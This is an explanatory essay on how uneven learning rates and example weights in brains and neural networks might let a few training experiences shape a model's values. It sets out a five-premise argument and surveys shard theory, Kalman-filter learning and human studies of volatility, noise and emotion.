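# How uneven learning rates can distort the values acquired in training

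## How one experience changes a learner, and the argument to be tested

Brains and artificial neural networks both learn through a long series of small corrections. When something differs from what the learner expected, the learner shifts its expectation part of the way towards what happened. The learning rate sets how far one error moves a belief or a network's parameters (the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the network does with an input). People learn more from some events than from others, and the algorithms that train networks also give some examples more weight. Since AI companies now use training to give their models values as well as skills, a small set of heavily weighted experiences might determine those values.

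### One update in a neural network

The loss measures how wrong a network's outputs are on some examples. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It determines the direction and size of the parameter change for each example, because the loss falls fastest when the parameters move against the gradient. Training algorithms usually average the gradients over a batch of examples before changing the parameters. The optimizer is the rule that turns the averaged gradient into a parameter change. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters.

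Take a network with a single parameter, w, which outputs w whatever the input. Let the loss on an example with target y be half the squared error, ½(y − w)². Its slope is −(y − w), so SGD with learning rate η gives:

new w = old w + η × (average of y − w over the batch)

Suppose that w is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the four targets in the batch are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5. The prediction errors (what happened minus what the network expected) are −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 1.0. Their average is 0.25, so w moves to 0.525. The first three errors cancel out, so the whole change comes from the fourth example. All four examples are weighted equally, but the fourth moves w because its surprise, meaning the size of its prediction error regardless of sign, is so large.

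An example weight multiplies one example's contribution to the update. If the fourth example has a weight of 3, the average becomes 0.75 and w moves to 0.575. Over many updates, the extra weight makes w settle at 1.0, as if the batch held three copies of the fourth example, instead of at 0.75, the mean of the four targets. Doubling the learning rate for all four examples would change how fast w approaches its end point in either case, but not where it settles.

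A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. If that probability is p, the pull on the token's score at the network's output is 1 − p. The pull is 0.1 for a token the model gave a probability of 90 per cent, and 0.99 for one it gave 1 per cent. The more surprising token therefore has about ten times the pull, but the pull can't exceed 1, whereas under squared error it has no upper limit.

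### The same rule in psychology

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, two psychologists at Yale, arrived at nearly the same equation in 1972. Their subject was classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to expect food, say, on hearing a bell. In words, the new estimate equals the old estimate plus a rate times the error. For a cue X the full rule is:

change in V(X) = α × β × (λ − V(total))

V(X) is how strongly the cue predicts the outcome, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and V(total) is the sum of the predictions from all the cues present. The rate is the product of α, which represents the cue's salience, and β, which depends on the outcome. Both are between 0 and 1. (Salience can also mean, more broadly, whatever makes an experience draw more learning than others, such as surprise, emotion or novelty.) With a combined rate of 0.2 and λ at 1, the strength of a new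 cue rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. Each pairing adds less than the one before because the animal is less surprised.

The sum over cues explains an effect called blocking. Suppose a light already predicts food perfectly, and the experimenter then adds a tone to the light. The total prediction is still 1, so the error is zero and the animal learns nothing about the tone, although tone and food occur together every time. How much an experience teaches the learner therefore depends on what the learner expected beforehand, which depends on the order of its experiences. Rescorla and Wagner kept α and β constant throughout learning, but later models let the rate rise and fall with the learner's uncertainty.

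### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes pretraining as learning to predict what comes next in a document. Supervised fine-tuning continues this prediction on a much smaller set of chosen demonstrations, such as good answers to users' requests. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers ranked by a person or another model, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, these receive reward scores, and the update makes whatever preceded a high score more probable. Post-training refers to all the stages after pretraining.

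*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that the usual post-training methods all work by changing the effective distribution of data the model trains on, and so shape its inner workings only indirectly. Weighting a training example does this too, since a weight of 3 leads to the same end point as adding two extra copies of the example. But an algorithm can impose weights that nobody chose, unlike the data, which developers choose on purpose.

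### What counts as a learned value

Learned values are a trained model's stable tendencies to prefer, choose or endorse some things over others, as measured by its behaviour. For example, a model that favours one kind of applicant in hiring decisions, across many wordings of the task, has a learned value, whether or not its developers wanted it. A badly learned fact, such as the wrong spelling of a rare surname, is not a learned value.

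Experimenters can apply the definition, but it leaves out the mechanism. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data, compute their outputs in different ways, and therefore generalise differently. Two models might show the same values in every test but behave differently in a situation that nobody tried.

It also leaves out distinctions that matter in people. Quintin Pope, a researcher interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2023), separates the plans that come to mind from the preferences a person uses to choose among them. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people immediately think of firefighters rescuing her, and never consider the many plans that would get her out dead. A test that offers a model two ready-made options measures only how it chooses between them. Pope adds that people endorse some preferences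 on reflection, such as the wish to remain a good person, but would give up others without regret, such as being better at one programming language than another. A behavioural measure counts both kinds of preference alike, and it does not show whether anything in the model resembles wanting.

### Shard theory: values built from reinforcement

In 2022, Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory, an account of how single experiences could add up to values. Most of the debate about it has taken place on internet forums. A shard is an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has built up and that is active only in some contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person whose reward centre responds to a friend's smile. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such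 as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and similar thoughts then come more easily in similar settings.

Pope and Turner expect something similar in networks that learn by reinforcement. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that the agent will not by default come to value the reward itself. If so, a model's values depend on which computations happened to be running before each reward and how strongly each update reinforced them, and nobody can infer those values from the reward function.

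On AXRP, Pope gave a speculative example of how unequal learning could affect human values. Infants probably pay more attention to faces than to other things they see. This bias is neither a reward nor a prediction target, but it changes what a child learns most about, and so which values are likely to form.

Turner has also suggested that established tendencies attract further learning. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a hypothetical agent that receives reward near diamonds and already has a crude tendency to approach any diamond it sees. When the agent solves a new maze and is rewarded at the diamond at the end, the update strengthens this tendency, which helped guide it there, and perhaps also creates a new tendency to solve mazes. The diamond tendency grows most because diamonds are present at every reward and mazes only at some. Turner also expects the established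 concept of a diamond to leave little gradient for rival concepts. This resembles blocking, in which a cue that already predicts the reward leaves little error for learning about a new cue.

There are reasons to doubt this mechanism. A gradient step strengthens every part of the network that would have helped to produce the rewarded behaviour, including parts that are still weak. In a very large network, each parameter also moves so little that an early tendency may have almost no head start. And in the account itself, an occasional reward given by mistake only weakly reinforces some irrelevant habit and does no harm if it stays rare, which is evidence against one kind of dominance. Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, is less optimistic about a related case, in which an agent does something useless just before the act that earns the reward. Lang thinks the update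 will probably strengthen the useless act as well, at least for a time. Lang also found it difficult to extract falsifiable predictions about trained agents from shard theory.

One objection to shard theory as an account of humans is that it neglects top-down influences. Neuroscientists distinguish the attention that a stimulus captures, because it is bright, sudden or linked to past reward, from the attention that a person directs towards a goal. Someone on a diet can notice the juice, want it, and still take water. People also adopt many of their long-term aims from what others tell or show them, without any reward of their own to reinforce those aims, and they can weigh one experience against another years later. A heavily weighted experience therefore need not determine what a person ends up valuing. One contributor to the 2026 forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory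 in light of chain-of-thought agents?* called shard theory a better theory of animals than of adult humans, but a fair description of how current language models make decisions.

Pope has a partial answer. The context that activates a shard can be the person's own state of mind, so a concern for health that is active during planning can lead the person to keep the biscuits out of sight, where they won't trigger the craving. This lets the theory account for deliberation, but if any thought can serve as a context, it becomes harder to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

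*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a rival account of language models that gives reinforcement a smaller role. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this account is right, a few post-training examples could change a model's values widely by changing which character it plays, even if no example had a large weight. An experiment in which a small data set shifts values therefore does not by itself show that unequal weights were the cause.

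### The argument in five premises

Neither account has to be true for the argument about unequal weights to work. It needs five premises, and each could fail.

1. A model learns its values from its experiences in training. This fails if the architecture, or broad regularities that any large body of data would contain, fix the values whatever the particular experiences.
2. Training gives experiences unequal weight. This fails if the differences are slight, or average out over many batches.
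3. The weight tracks something other than what the trainer cares about, such as rarity or surprise. This fails if the heavily weighted examples are the ones the trainer would have chosen to stress.
4. The inequality survives to the end of training. This fails if later examples wash it out, or if a network large enough to fit every example arrives at the same place whatever the weights.
5. The inequality reaches values, and not only skills or facts. This fails if its effects stop at such things as rare words or image classes.

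The conclusion is that some experiences dominate learned values, meaning that their influence is far out of proportion to their share of the training data. An experience's influence is the difference that leaving it out would make to the final model. Strictly, the conclusion follows from the premises only if the inequality is large. Someone who thought each of the five premises was 80 per cent likely, and independent of the others, would put the chance that all five are true at about one in three.

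Pope's own view of people challenges the first premise. Pope told AXRP that blind people have almost the same moral values as sighted people, although their brains receive very different data, and that human values are therefore probably robust to large changes in experience. The observation is reasonable, but it concerns people who lack one sense and otherwise have ordinary experiences. It is weak evidence about whether a few strongly weighted events can shift the values of an individual person or model.

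The third premise differs from the others because dominance could occur without it. Developers often want dominance, since they intend a small post-training set to affect the model's behavior more than a vast amount of pretraining text does. Dominance becomes distortion only when the weight given to each experience depends on something the developers did not intend. Unequal weight can also be good for learning, since a learner that knows little about its surroundings should change more in response to each new piece of evidence than one that already knows them well.

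## Uncertainty and the speed of learning in brains

In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) use an example like the following to show that the same surprise can call for opposite responses. One morning, the drive to work takes twice as long as usual. If a lorry has broken down, the road will probably be clear tomorrow and the driver should keep to the same route. If roadworks have begun, the driver's past experience of the route is out of date and they should consider another.

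Researchers call the two causes volatility and stochasticity. Volatility is how fast the true state of the world changes. When it is high, the learning rate should be high too, because old evidence soon goes out of date. Stochasticity is random noise in individual outcomes, and the learning rate should be low when there is a lot of it, because one outcome is then a poor guide to the next. The driver sees only the journey times, though, and both causes make them vary.

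The experiments on this problem measure expectations about food, shocks, money or prices, and none of those described here measured lasting values. They can test whether brains weight experiences unequally, and whether the weights depend on what the learner needs to know or on something else. These questions correspond to the second and third premises of the argument, applied to brains.

### Mackintosh against Pearce and Hall

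Nicholas Mackintosh argued in 1975 that a cue's salience, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule treats as fixed, changes with experience, and that animals come to learn faster about cues that have reliably predicted outcomes. In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall argued instead that animals learn fastest about cues that were recently followed by surprising outcomes, because an animal has little left to learn about a cue whose consequences it already predicts.

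Experiments support both theories. Hall and Pearce trained rats to expect a moderate shock after a tone, then made the shock stronger. Rats that had a few trials of the tone without any shock just before the change learned about the stronger shock much faster than the others did. The partial reinforcement extinction effect supports Mackintosh's theory, because in this case a history of surprises slows later learning. Experimenters reward one cue every time and another only half the time, then stop all rewards. Animals stop expecting a reward sooner for the cue that was always rewarded, even though it had been rewarded more often.

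Many models of human learning combine Pearce and Hall's idea with the error correction of Rescorla and Wagner. Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025), in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, give a common version of this hybrid rule:

new belief = old belief + γ × η × (outcome − old belief)

new η = ω × old η + (1 − ω) × |outcome − old belief|

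The learning rate is γ × η, where γ is a constant and η rises and falls with the size of recent prediction errors. Another constant, ω, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly η changes.

Suppose a person puts the chance of a reward at 0.8, and that η is 0.2, ω is 0.6 and γ is 1. No reward comes. The error is −0.8, so the belief falls by 0.16 to 0.64, while η rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. If no reward comes next time either, the error is −0.64 and the belief falls by 0.28. The second omission is less surprising than the first but moves the belief further, because the first raised the learning rate.

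### The Kalman filter

The hybrid rule describes how a learning rate might change, but not what it should be. The Kalman filter, a standard statistical method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, gives an exact answer in a simple case where the true value takes a random step on every trial and each outcome equals the true value plus random noise. The variance of the steps is the volatility, v, and the variance of the noise is the stochasticity, s.

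The learner has a best estimate of the true value, and w is the variance of its uncertainty about that estimate. By the time the next outcome arrives the true value has taken another step, so the uncertainty has grown to w + v. The learner now moves its estimate by a fraction α of the prediction error. A share 1 − α of its old error remains, and a share α of the noise gets into the estimate. The expected squared error is therefore:

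(1 − α)² × (w + v) + α² × s

If α is too small, much of the old error remains, and if it is too large, much of the noise gets in. The expression is smallest where its slope with respect to α is zero, which gives the Kalman rate:

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

After the update, the learner's uncertainty is (1 − α) × (w + v), which becomes w on the next trial. The learning rate α rises with volatility and the learner's uncertainty, and falls with stochasticity.

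Unequal learning rates need not give experiences unequal influence. Suppose that the true value never changes, so v is 0, and that the learner starts out knowing nothing. The Kalman rate is then 1 for the first outcome, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, which makes the estimate the average of the outcomes so far. After a hundred outcomes, each has a weight of 1/100, even though the first moved the estimate much further than the hundredth did. A high learning rate gives an experience a lasting advantage only if later rates fail to even it out.

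When v and s have fixed, known values, the Kalman rate depends only on how many outcomes the learner has seen, not on what they were. The omitted shocks would therefore have made no difference to Hall and Pearce's rats. A learner that behaves like those rats must also estimate the noise from experience. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) added a second error-correcting rule to the filter, which estimates volatility from the outcomes and brings the filter close to the hybrid Pearce-Hall rule. But such a learner estimates only volatility, so it treats extra noise as a sign of change.

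### Mistaking noise for change

Suppose w is 1, v is 1 and s is 8. The Kalman rate is then 2/10, or 0.2, so an outcome 10 units above expectation moves the estimate by 2 units. A second learner that has the same uncertainty but mistakes the noise for change uses a v of 8 and an s of 1. Its rate is 9/10, or 0.9, so the same outcome moves its estimate by 9 units, 4.5 times as far.

Both learners expected prediction errors with a variance of w + v + s = 10, so the outcome surprised them equally. They disagree only about its cause. How far a surprising event shifts a belief can depend much more on what the learner thinks caused it than on how surprising it is.

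The second learner also forgets the event sooner. If the next outcome is back at the old level, the first learner's estimate is still about 1.5 units too high, while the second learner's is only about 0.9 too high. Mistaking noise for change makes beliefs jump about, but each odd outcome dominates only briefly. The effect lasts longer only if something else happens, such as the learner acting on the belief before correcting it. For example, a driver who abandons a good route after one bad morning gets no further evidence about it.

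Successive outcomes resemble each other when the true value drifts, but not when the noise is large. Several slow journeys in a row suggest roadworks, whereas times that go up and down from day to day suggest chance. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, built a simulated learner that uses this difference. It holds many pairs of guesses about v and s (about a hundred are enough), runs a Kalman filter for each pair, and gives more weight to the pairs that predict the outcomes well. Noise and change compete as explanations, because attributing variability to noise leaves the learner less reason to infer change.

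They then disabled the learner's estimates of stochasticity and volatility one at a time. Without the stochasticity estimate, the learner learned faster when the noise increased, and without the volatility estimate, it learned more slowly when the world changed faster. In both cases it adjusted its learning rate in the wrong direction, which is worse than ignoring the missing factor.

The intact learner also reconciles the two animal experiments. Its learning rate rises when a few shocks are omitted after a long stable period, because the omissions suggest that something has changed. The rate stays low when a cue brings a reward half the time from the start, because the outcomes look noisy. This settles only part of the old dispute, since Mackintosh's theory also covers how cues compete for attention when an animal meets several at once.

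Some evidence that brains estimate volatility and noise separately comes from damage to the amygdala, a deep brain region involved in learning associations. In healthy rats, a sudden change in the relation between a light, a tone and food speeds up later learning. Rats with damage to the amygdala's central nucleus learned more slowly after such a change than similar rats that had experienced no change. The simulated learner shows the same reversal when it can't detect volatility and treats the surprises as noise. However, Piray and Daw fitted this account to existing results, and they accept that many of the individual results may have other explanations.

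### Volatility and noise in human experiments

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known study of how people learn in volatile conditions. Eighteen people chose repeatedly between two options and had to learn how likely each was to be rewarded. The probabilities were stable for 120 trials and changeable for 170, and people used higher learning rates in the changeable period. A statistically ideal learner that tracked volatility, with no learning parameters fitted to the participants, predicted 87 per cent of their choices, according to the paper's supplement. A model with one constant learning rate for each person predicted 85 per cent. When people saw each outcome, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, followed the ideal learner's estimate of volatility.

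*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* (Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2023) shows the size of the effect more clearly. Twenty people imagined that they ran a farming business and predicted the weekly prices of wheat, chicken and beans. All three prices had the same random noise, but they differed in how much the underlying market price moved. The mean learning rate was 0.39 for the product whose market price never moved, 0.55 for the product with low volatility and 0.75 for the product with high volatility.

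The rates are in the right order, but 0.39 is far too high for a constant price, where the best rate falls towards zero with more observations. In a second experiment, Story and colleagues told 47 participants that one market price would stay at £25. The mean rate was 0.03 for that product and 0.68 for a volatile one, close to the best possible rate of 0.75. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people can ignore noise when told that nothing is changing, and overreact to it when they have to find this out themselves.

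Matthew Nassar and colleagues varied the noise instead. They asked people to predict a number that was usually stable but occasionally jumped, with random noise hiding its exact value. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 10, while the jumps averaged 100. People's learning rates were lower when the noise was larger, and rose just after a jump.

These studies varied only one kind of noise at a time, which Piray and Daw see as a general weakness of the field. In tasks like that of Behrens and colleagues, each choice either pays or doesn't, so the probability of payment determines how noisy the outcomes are, and experimenters can't vary the noise separately. A person who mistook all variability for change would still learn faster in the volatile period and would appear to adjust correctly. In Nassar's task, the jumps were so much larger than the noise that people could hardly confuse the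 two.

Pulcu and Browning therefore varied both noise and change, and chose levels at which each spread the outcomes over a similar range. Seventy people chose between two shapes, each of which brought a win and a loss of up to £1. In volatile blocks, the average payoff moved between a low range (25 to 40 pence) and a high one (60 to 75) every 9 to 15 trials. In noisy blocks, the standard deviation of the outcomes was 35 pence instead of 5. The researchers told participants that the better shape might change, but did not mention the two kinds of uncertainty.

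People learned faster when volatility was high, as they should. Noise had no overall effect on their learning rates, but it raised them in the blocks without volatility, as it would if people mistook noise for change.

To explore the cause, Pulcu and Browning built an ideal learner that estimates both volatility and noise, then made its estimates coarser until its choices resembled each participant's. The noise estimate became coarser than the volatility estimate, and the coarsened learner often mistook noisy periods for volatile ones. When the researchers sorted the trials by this learner's estimates instead of the true conditions, participants' learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise, as they should in theory. They conclude that people respond rationally to inaccurate estimates.

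Pulcu and Browning acknowledge that their argument is partly circular, because they chose the amount of blurring to match the same choices that it then explains. Pupil size provided a more independent check, since it reflects activity in the brain's arousal system. Pupils were larger in the noisy blocks, contrary to the theory. When the data were sorted by the blurred learner's estimates, pupils were larger when volatility seemed high and smaller when noise seemed high. But the blurred learner's estimates of noise explained pupil size only slightly better than the ideal learner's (p = 0.04), and its estimates of volatility explained it no better. In an assessment published with the paper, the editors called the evidence compelling but saw a need for wider formal comparisons between models.

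Larger studies give a more favourable picture of human learning. Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility*, found in two large experiments that people can separate volatility from stochasticity just by watching outcomes. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, confirmed this with 2,532 people, who moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements provided the volatility and the wind provided the stochasticity. On average, people learned faster when the bird moved more, and slower when the wind was stronger. This result doesn't depend on fitting a model of learning, because the researchers measured each learning rate directly from how far people moved the bucket for a given error.

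Participants varied widely around the average. Fang and Piray classed 526 participants as clearly sensitive to both kinds of uncertainty in the right directions. Another 349, about one in seven, learned faster in strong wind. This group scored higher on anxiety and depression than the 315 who learned more slowly when the bird moved more. The remaining participants fitted none of the three patterns. Each person completed only one block under each condition, so chance must have put some people in the wrong group.

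The instructions may explain much of the disagreement with Pulcu and Browning. Fang and Piray told their participants that the bird and the wind were separate sources of variation, but not how strong each was. If the instructions are the reason, misattribution is most likely when nobody has told the learner that noise and change are different, which is usually the case outside a laboratory.

The rule that volatility speeds up learning has exceptions. In *Environmental uncertainty shapes human effort learning* (Bi, Grohn and colleagues, 2026), people squeezed a hand grip without knowing in advance how much force they would need. The 28 people in the analysis learned more slowly when the required force was noisier, as expected, but also when it changed more often. Earlier studies of reaching movements also found slower learning when conditions switched rapidly. The Kalman filter assumes that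 a change lasts, at least until the next random step. Fast learning is less useful if conditions often switch back before the learner can use what it has learned.

### When an outcome sets its own learning rate

In the hybrid Pearce-Hall rule, a surprising outcome raises the learning rate for whatever comes next, while the outcome itself has its effect at the old rate. The extra weight goes to the events that follow. Ikwunne and colleagues proposed a different rule, in which the rate depends on the present error:

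learning rate = (outcome − old belief)² / 4κ

change in belief = (outcome − old belief)³ / 4κ

This is called the cubic model. It applies to outcomes between 0 and 1, and κ is a positive number fitted to each person, where larger values mean slower learning. If κ is 0.25, the learning rate is the square of the error, so an error of 0.1 moves the belief by 0.001 and an error of 0.9 moves it by 0.729. The second error is 9 times as large but moves the belief 729 times as far, whereas with a constant learning rate it would move it 9 times as far.

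The evidence for the cubic model itself is poor. When Ikwunne and colleagues reanalysed the data of Behrens and colleagues, four different learning rules fitted almost equally well. The difference between the stable and volatile periods was statistically significant under only two of the four, including the cubic one, so even this classic result depends partly on the choice of model. In their own experiment, with 32 people, the cubic model fitted worst.

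The paper favours a more flexible rule, the exponential-logarithmic model, in which the learning rate can follow many curves as the error grows. This model did better than the cubic and hybrid rules on data from an earlier experiment, in which 25 people placed a bucket to catch particles. Their learning rates rose with the size of the error and levelled off once it passed about a fifth of the possible range. But in the paper's own experiment, a plain Rescorla-Wagner rule with one constant rate scored slightly better than the flexible rule on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The pupil data gave some support to a rate set by the present error, since the signal linked to the learning rate built up while people looked at the outcome.

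Whether such a rule is sensible depends on what causes large errors. In Nassar's task, an error of 60 when the noise has a standard deviation of 10 almost certainly means that the number has jumped, so the learner should move their estimate nearly all the way to the new outcome. If extreme outcomes are a normal part of a stable world, the same response gives them too much weight.

Koch, Zika and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of surprise on reinforcement learning in younger and older adults*, studied a stable world of this kind. Their 102 participants chose between options with low, middle and high average payoffs that never changed. The middle option usually paid well, but one time in five it paid about 35 points less, which was below the low option's average. After one of these bad outcomes, older adults became 17.6 percentage points less likely to choose the middle option over the low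 one, although the middle option was still better. For younger adults the drop was 6.6 percentage points, which was not statistically reliable.

Koch and colleagues compared several models, and the best on average was one in which the present surprise sets the learning rate. A model with separate rates for good and bad surprises did almost as well, and the two were hard to distinguish in this task because most of the large surprises were bad. Only 43 of the 102 people had a higher fitted learning rate for large errors than for small ones. When the researchers simulated choices from the surprise model, their fitting method sometimes identified a constant learning rate instead. The choices show that some people, especially older ones, overreact to an occasional bad outcome, but the learning rule behind that reaction remains uncertain.

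## Emotion, valence and the experiences that count most

The older adults who turned away from a good option after one poor payoff may have reacted to the size of the surprise, or to the fact that it was bad. Psychologists call the goodness or badness of an outcome its valence, and use "affect" to cover both emotions and moods. Affect can change what someone learns from an event in four ways. Suppose a person expects a reward of 0.5, receives 1, and has a learning rate of 0.2. Without affect, their estimate rises to 0.6.

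| Route | What affect changes | Estimate after the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | The learning rate for whatever happens at the time, here doubled to 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Valence | The learning rate for good outcomes only, or for bad ones only, here 0.4 for good ones | 0.7 |
| Perception | The outcome itself, so that a reward of 1 feels like 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Memory | How firmly the person stores the event or how often it comes back, here one replay at the usual rate | 0.68 |

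A single choice can't show which of these routes produced it, but the routes can lead to different final estimates. If the reward of 1 keeps coming, the estimate settles at 1 in three of the cases, but at 1.5 for a person to whom the reward always feels like 1.5. Researchers have studied these routes by measuring licking, gambling choices and brain activity. Their results concern expectations and short-lived preferences, and apply to lasting values only by analogy.

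### Dopamine as an error signal or a learning rate

Certain neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in short bursts. On the standard view, the activity of these neurons signals the prediction error, rising when a reward is better than expected and dipping when an expected reward fails to arrive. Such a signal would determine both the direction and the size of learning. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, proposed instead that the bursts set the learning rate, which scales an error the brain computes elsewhere and so affects the size of learning but not its direction.

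In one experiment, thirsty mice heard a short tone and received sweetened water a second after it ended, whatever they did. Over about 800 trials they learned to collect the water sooner, partly by starting to lick in advance. Among nine mice, those with the largest dopamine response to the water in the first 100 trials ended up preparing for it the least (r = −0.85). This is the opposite of what we would expect if a larger dopamine response were a stronger teaching signal.

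To test the idea directly, the researchers used light to activate the dopamine neurons at the moment of reward, which roughly doubled the natural response. Five mice received this boost only on trials when they had licked before the reward arrived, and six others only when they had not. If dopamine signals an error or reinforces whatever came before it, boosting it after early licking should make the mice lick early more often.

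If dopamine sets the learning rate, the result depends on which errors the boost amplifies. A mouse that has licked in advance is already performing close to its best, so chance variation mostly makes it slower than it expected, and its errors are negative on average. A mouse that hasn't licked in advance can hardly do worse, so its errors tend to be positive. The boost should therefore reduce advance licking in the mice that received it after licking and increase it in the others, which is what happened.

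Much stronger stimulation had the opposite effect. When four more mice received large, prolonged bursts after advance licking, they licked more, as they would if dopamine were an error signal. Researchers commonly use stimulation this strong, which may be why earlier experiments fitted the standard view so well.

The groups were small and the mice learned only one task, so the standard view may still hold in other settings. Dopamine is not an emotion, although it responds to novel and salient events. But the experiment is good evidence that a brain can multiply the effect of selected moments, and that this can weaken the behaviour that came before the boost. It also suggests that an extreme signal can change the direction of learning as well as its speed, at least when an experimenter produces the signal artificially.

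### Past surprises in post-traumatic stress disorder

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) often react strongly to unexpected events. This might be because they learn faster from everything, or because surprises raise their learning rate too easily. Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Associability-modulated loss learning is increased in posttraumatic stress disorder*, tested these possibilities with 68 veterans who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan, 39 of whom had PTSD. The veterans chose repeatedly between two options and learned by trial and error which was better. In some blocks they chose to win money, and in others to avoid losing it.

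The researchers fitted the hybrid Pearce-Hall rule to the choices. In the notation used earlier, the constant γ scales every update, and 1 − ω is the weight of the latest surprise in setting the next learning rate. In the loss blocks, veterans with PTSD gave the latest surprise more weight (t(62) = 4.01), but γ did not differ reliably between the groups (t(62) = 0.63).

In the earlier example, a weight of 0.4 raised η from 0.2 to 0.44 after an error of 0.8. A weight of 0.8 would have raised it to 0.68, so the next loss, even an ordinary one, would have moved the belief about one and a half times as far.

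Depression, which often accompanies PTSD, doesn't seem to explain the result, because the veterans with PTSD also gave surprise more weight than 20 people who had major depression without PTSD. Brain scans were consistent with the choices, since activity in the amygdala and the insula (a region that processes bodily feelings) tracked the changing learning rate more closely in veterans with PTSD.

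All the veterans had lived through trauma, so exposure alone can't explain the difference. The study doesn't show whether PTSD changes the learning rule or whether people who already learn this way are more likely to develop PTSD. The two groups learned the task equally well, so giving surprise more weight did no visible harm in a game with small stakes.

Another study of veterans suggests that people can also differ in how they interpret the same event. Myers, Moustafa and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to Obtain Reward, but Not Avoid Punishment*, compared 48 men who had severe symptoms with 39 who had few or none. The men sorted pictures into two categories. For some pictures, a right answer earned points and a wrong one brought no feedback. For others, a wrong answer lost points and a right one brought no feedback. Men with severe symptoms did better on the reward pictures and no differently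 on the punishment ones. In the fitted model, the men with few symptoms valued the absence of feedback more highly, as if it meant that they had escaped a loss, so they had less reason to look for the answer that earned points.

### Separate rates for good and bad outcomes

Many models of choice use separate learning rates for outcomes that are better than expected and outcomes that are worse. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, review evidence that people often learn faster from good outcomes than from bad ones, and faster from outcomes that confirm a choice. Lavín, García and Fuentes (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, cite earlier studies in which the lower of two such rates was only about 30 per cent of the higher.

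Anxiety and depression seem to reverse the pattern. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of 27 studies with more than 3,000 participants. People with anxiety or depression learned faster from punishments and slower from rewards than healthy people did. The meta-analysis pooled the two conditions, so one may account for more of the result than the other.

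Even for anxiety alone, findings conflict. One study that Yamamori and Robinson discuss separated cognitive anxiety, such as worry, from somatic anxiety, such as sweating and tense muscles. People with more cognitive anxiety learned more from threats than from safety, while people with more somatic anxiety learned more from safety. Findings also conflict on how surprise alters the learning rate. Combat veterans with more severe PTSD symptoms changed their learning rates more after surprises, but socially anxious people changed theirs less. Other experiments found that anxious people adjust their rates too little when volatility changes.

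Some of this disagreement may come from using one word for several conditions. The methods add to it, because a fitted learning rate can include effects that the model leaves out. If someone feels losses more keenly but learns from them at the ordinary rate, fitting a model without a term for that feeling can produce a high learning rate for losses. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) cites a similar case, in which rewards have less effect on the later choices of people in a depressed mood. A lower valuation of the reward explains this better than a lower learning rate does.

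Someone who learns more slowly from bad outcomes than from good ones keeps expecting too much and is often disappointed. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this could produce a persistently low mood. If so, giving bad experiences too little weight may be as harmful as giving them too much.

### Mood and the size of a reward

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, tested whether mood changes how large a reward seems. Fifty-six people played a game with slot machines that sometimes paid 25 cents. They then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune and played two more games with new machines. At the end, they chose between machines that paid equally often but came from different games.

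People whose questionnaire answers indicated unstable moods preferred the machines they had encountered after the draw if they had won it, and those they had encountered before it if they had lost. People with stable moods showed no such bias. The draw did not change anyone's estimates of how often each machine paid, so it seems to have changed how much each payment felt worth. By the third game, the difference in reported mood between winners and losers was no longer statistically reliable, but the preferences still appeared in the final test. This result comes closest in this section to a learned value, because an event unrelated to the machines left some people preferring one machine to another that was just as good. The effect is statistically fragile, since it only just reached significance in each of the two groups tested.

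The model behind the study has one central formula:

felt reward = actual reward × f^m

Mood, m, runs from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). It follows a running average of recent prediction errors, so good surprises raise it. The constant f, which is specific to each person, sets how mood changes the felt reward. If f is 1, mood has no effect. If f is 1.2, a reward of 10 feels like 12 in the best mood and 8.3 in the worst. If f is below 1, good moods make rewards feel smaller.

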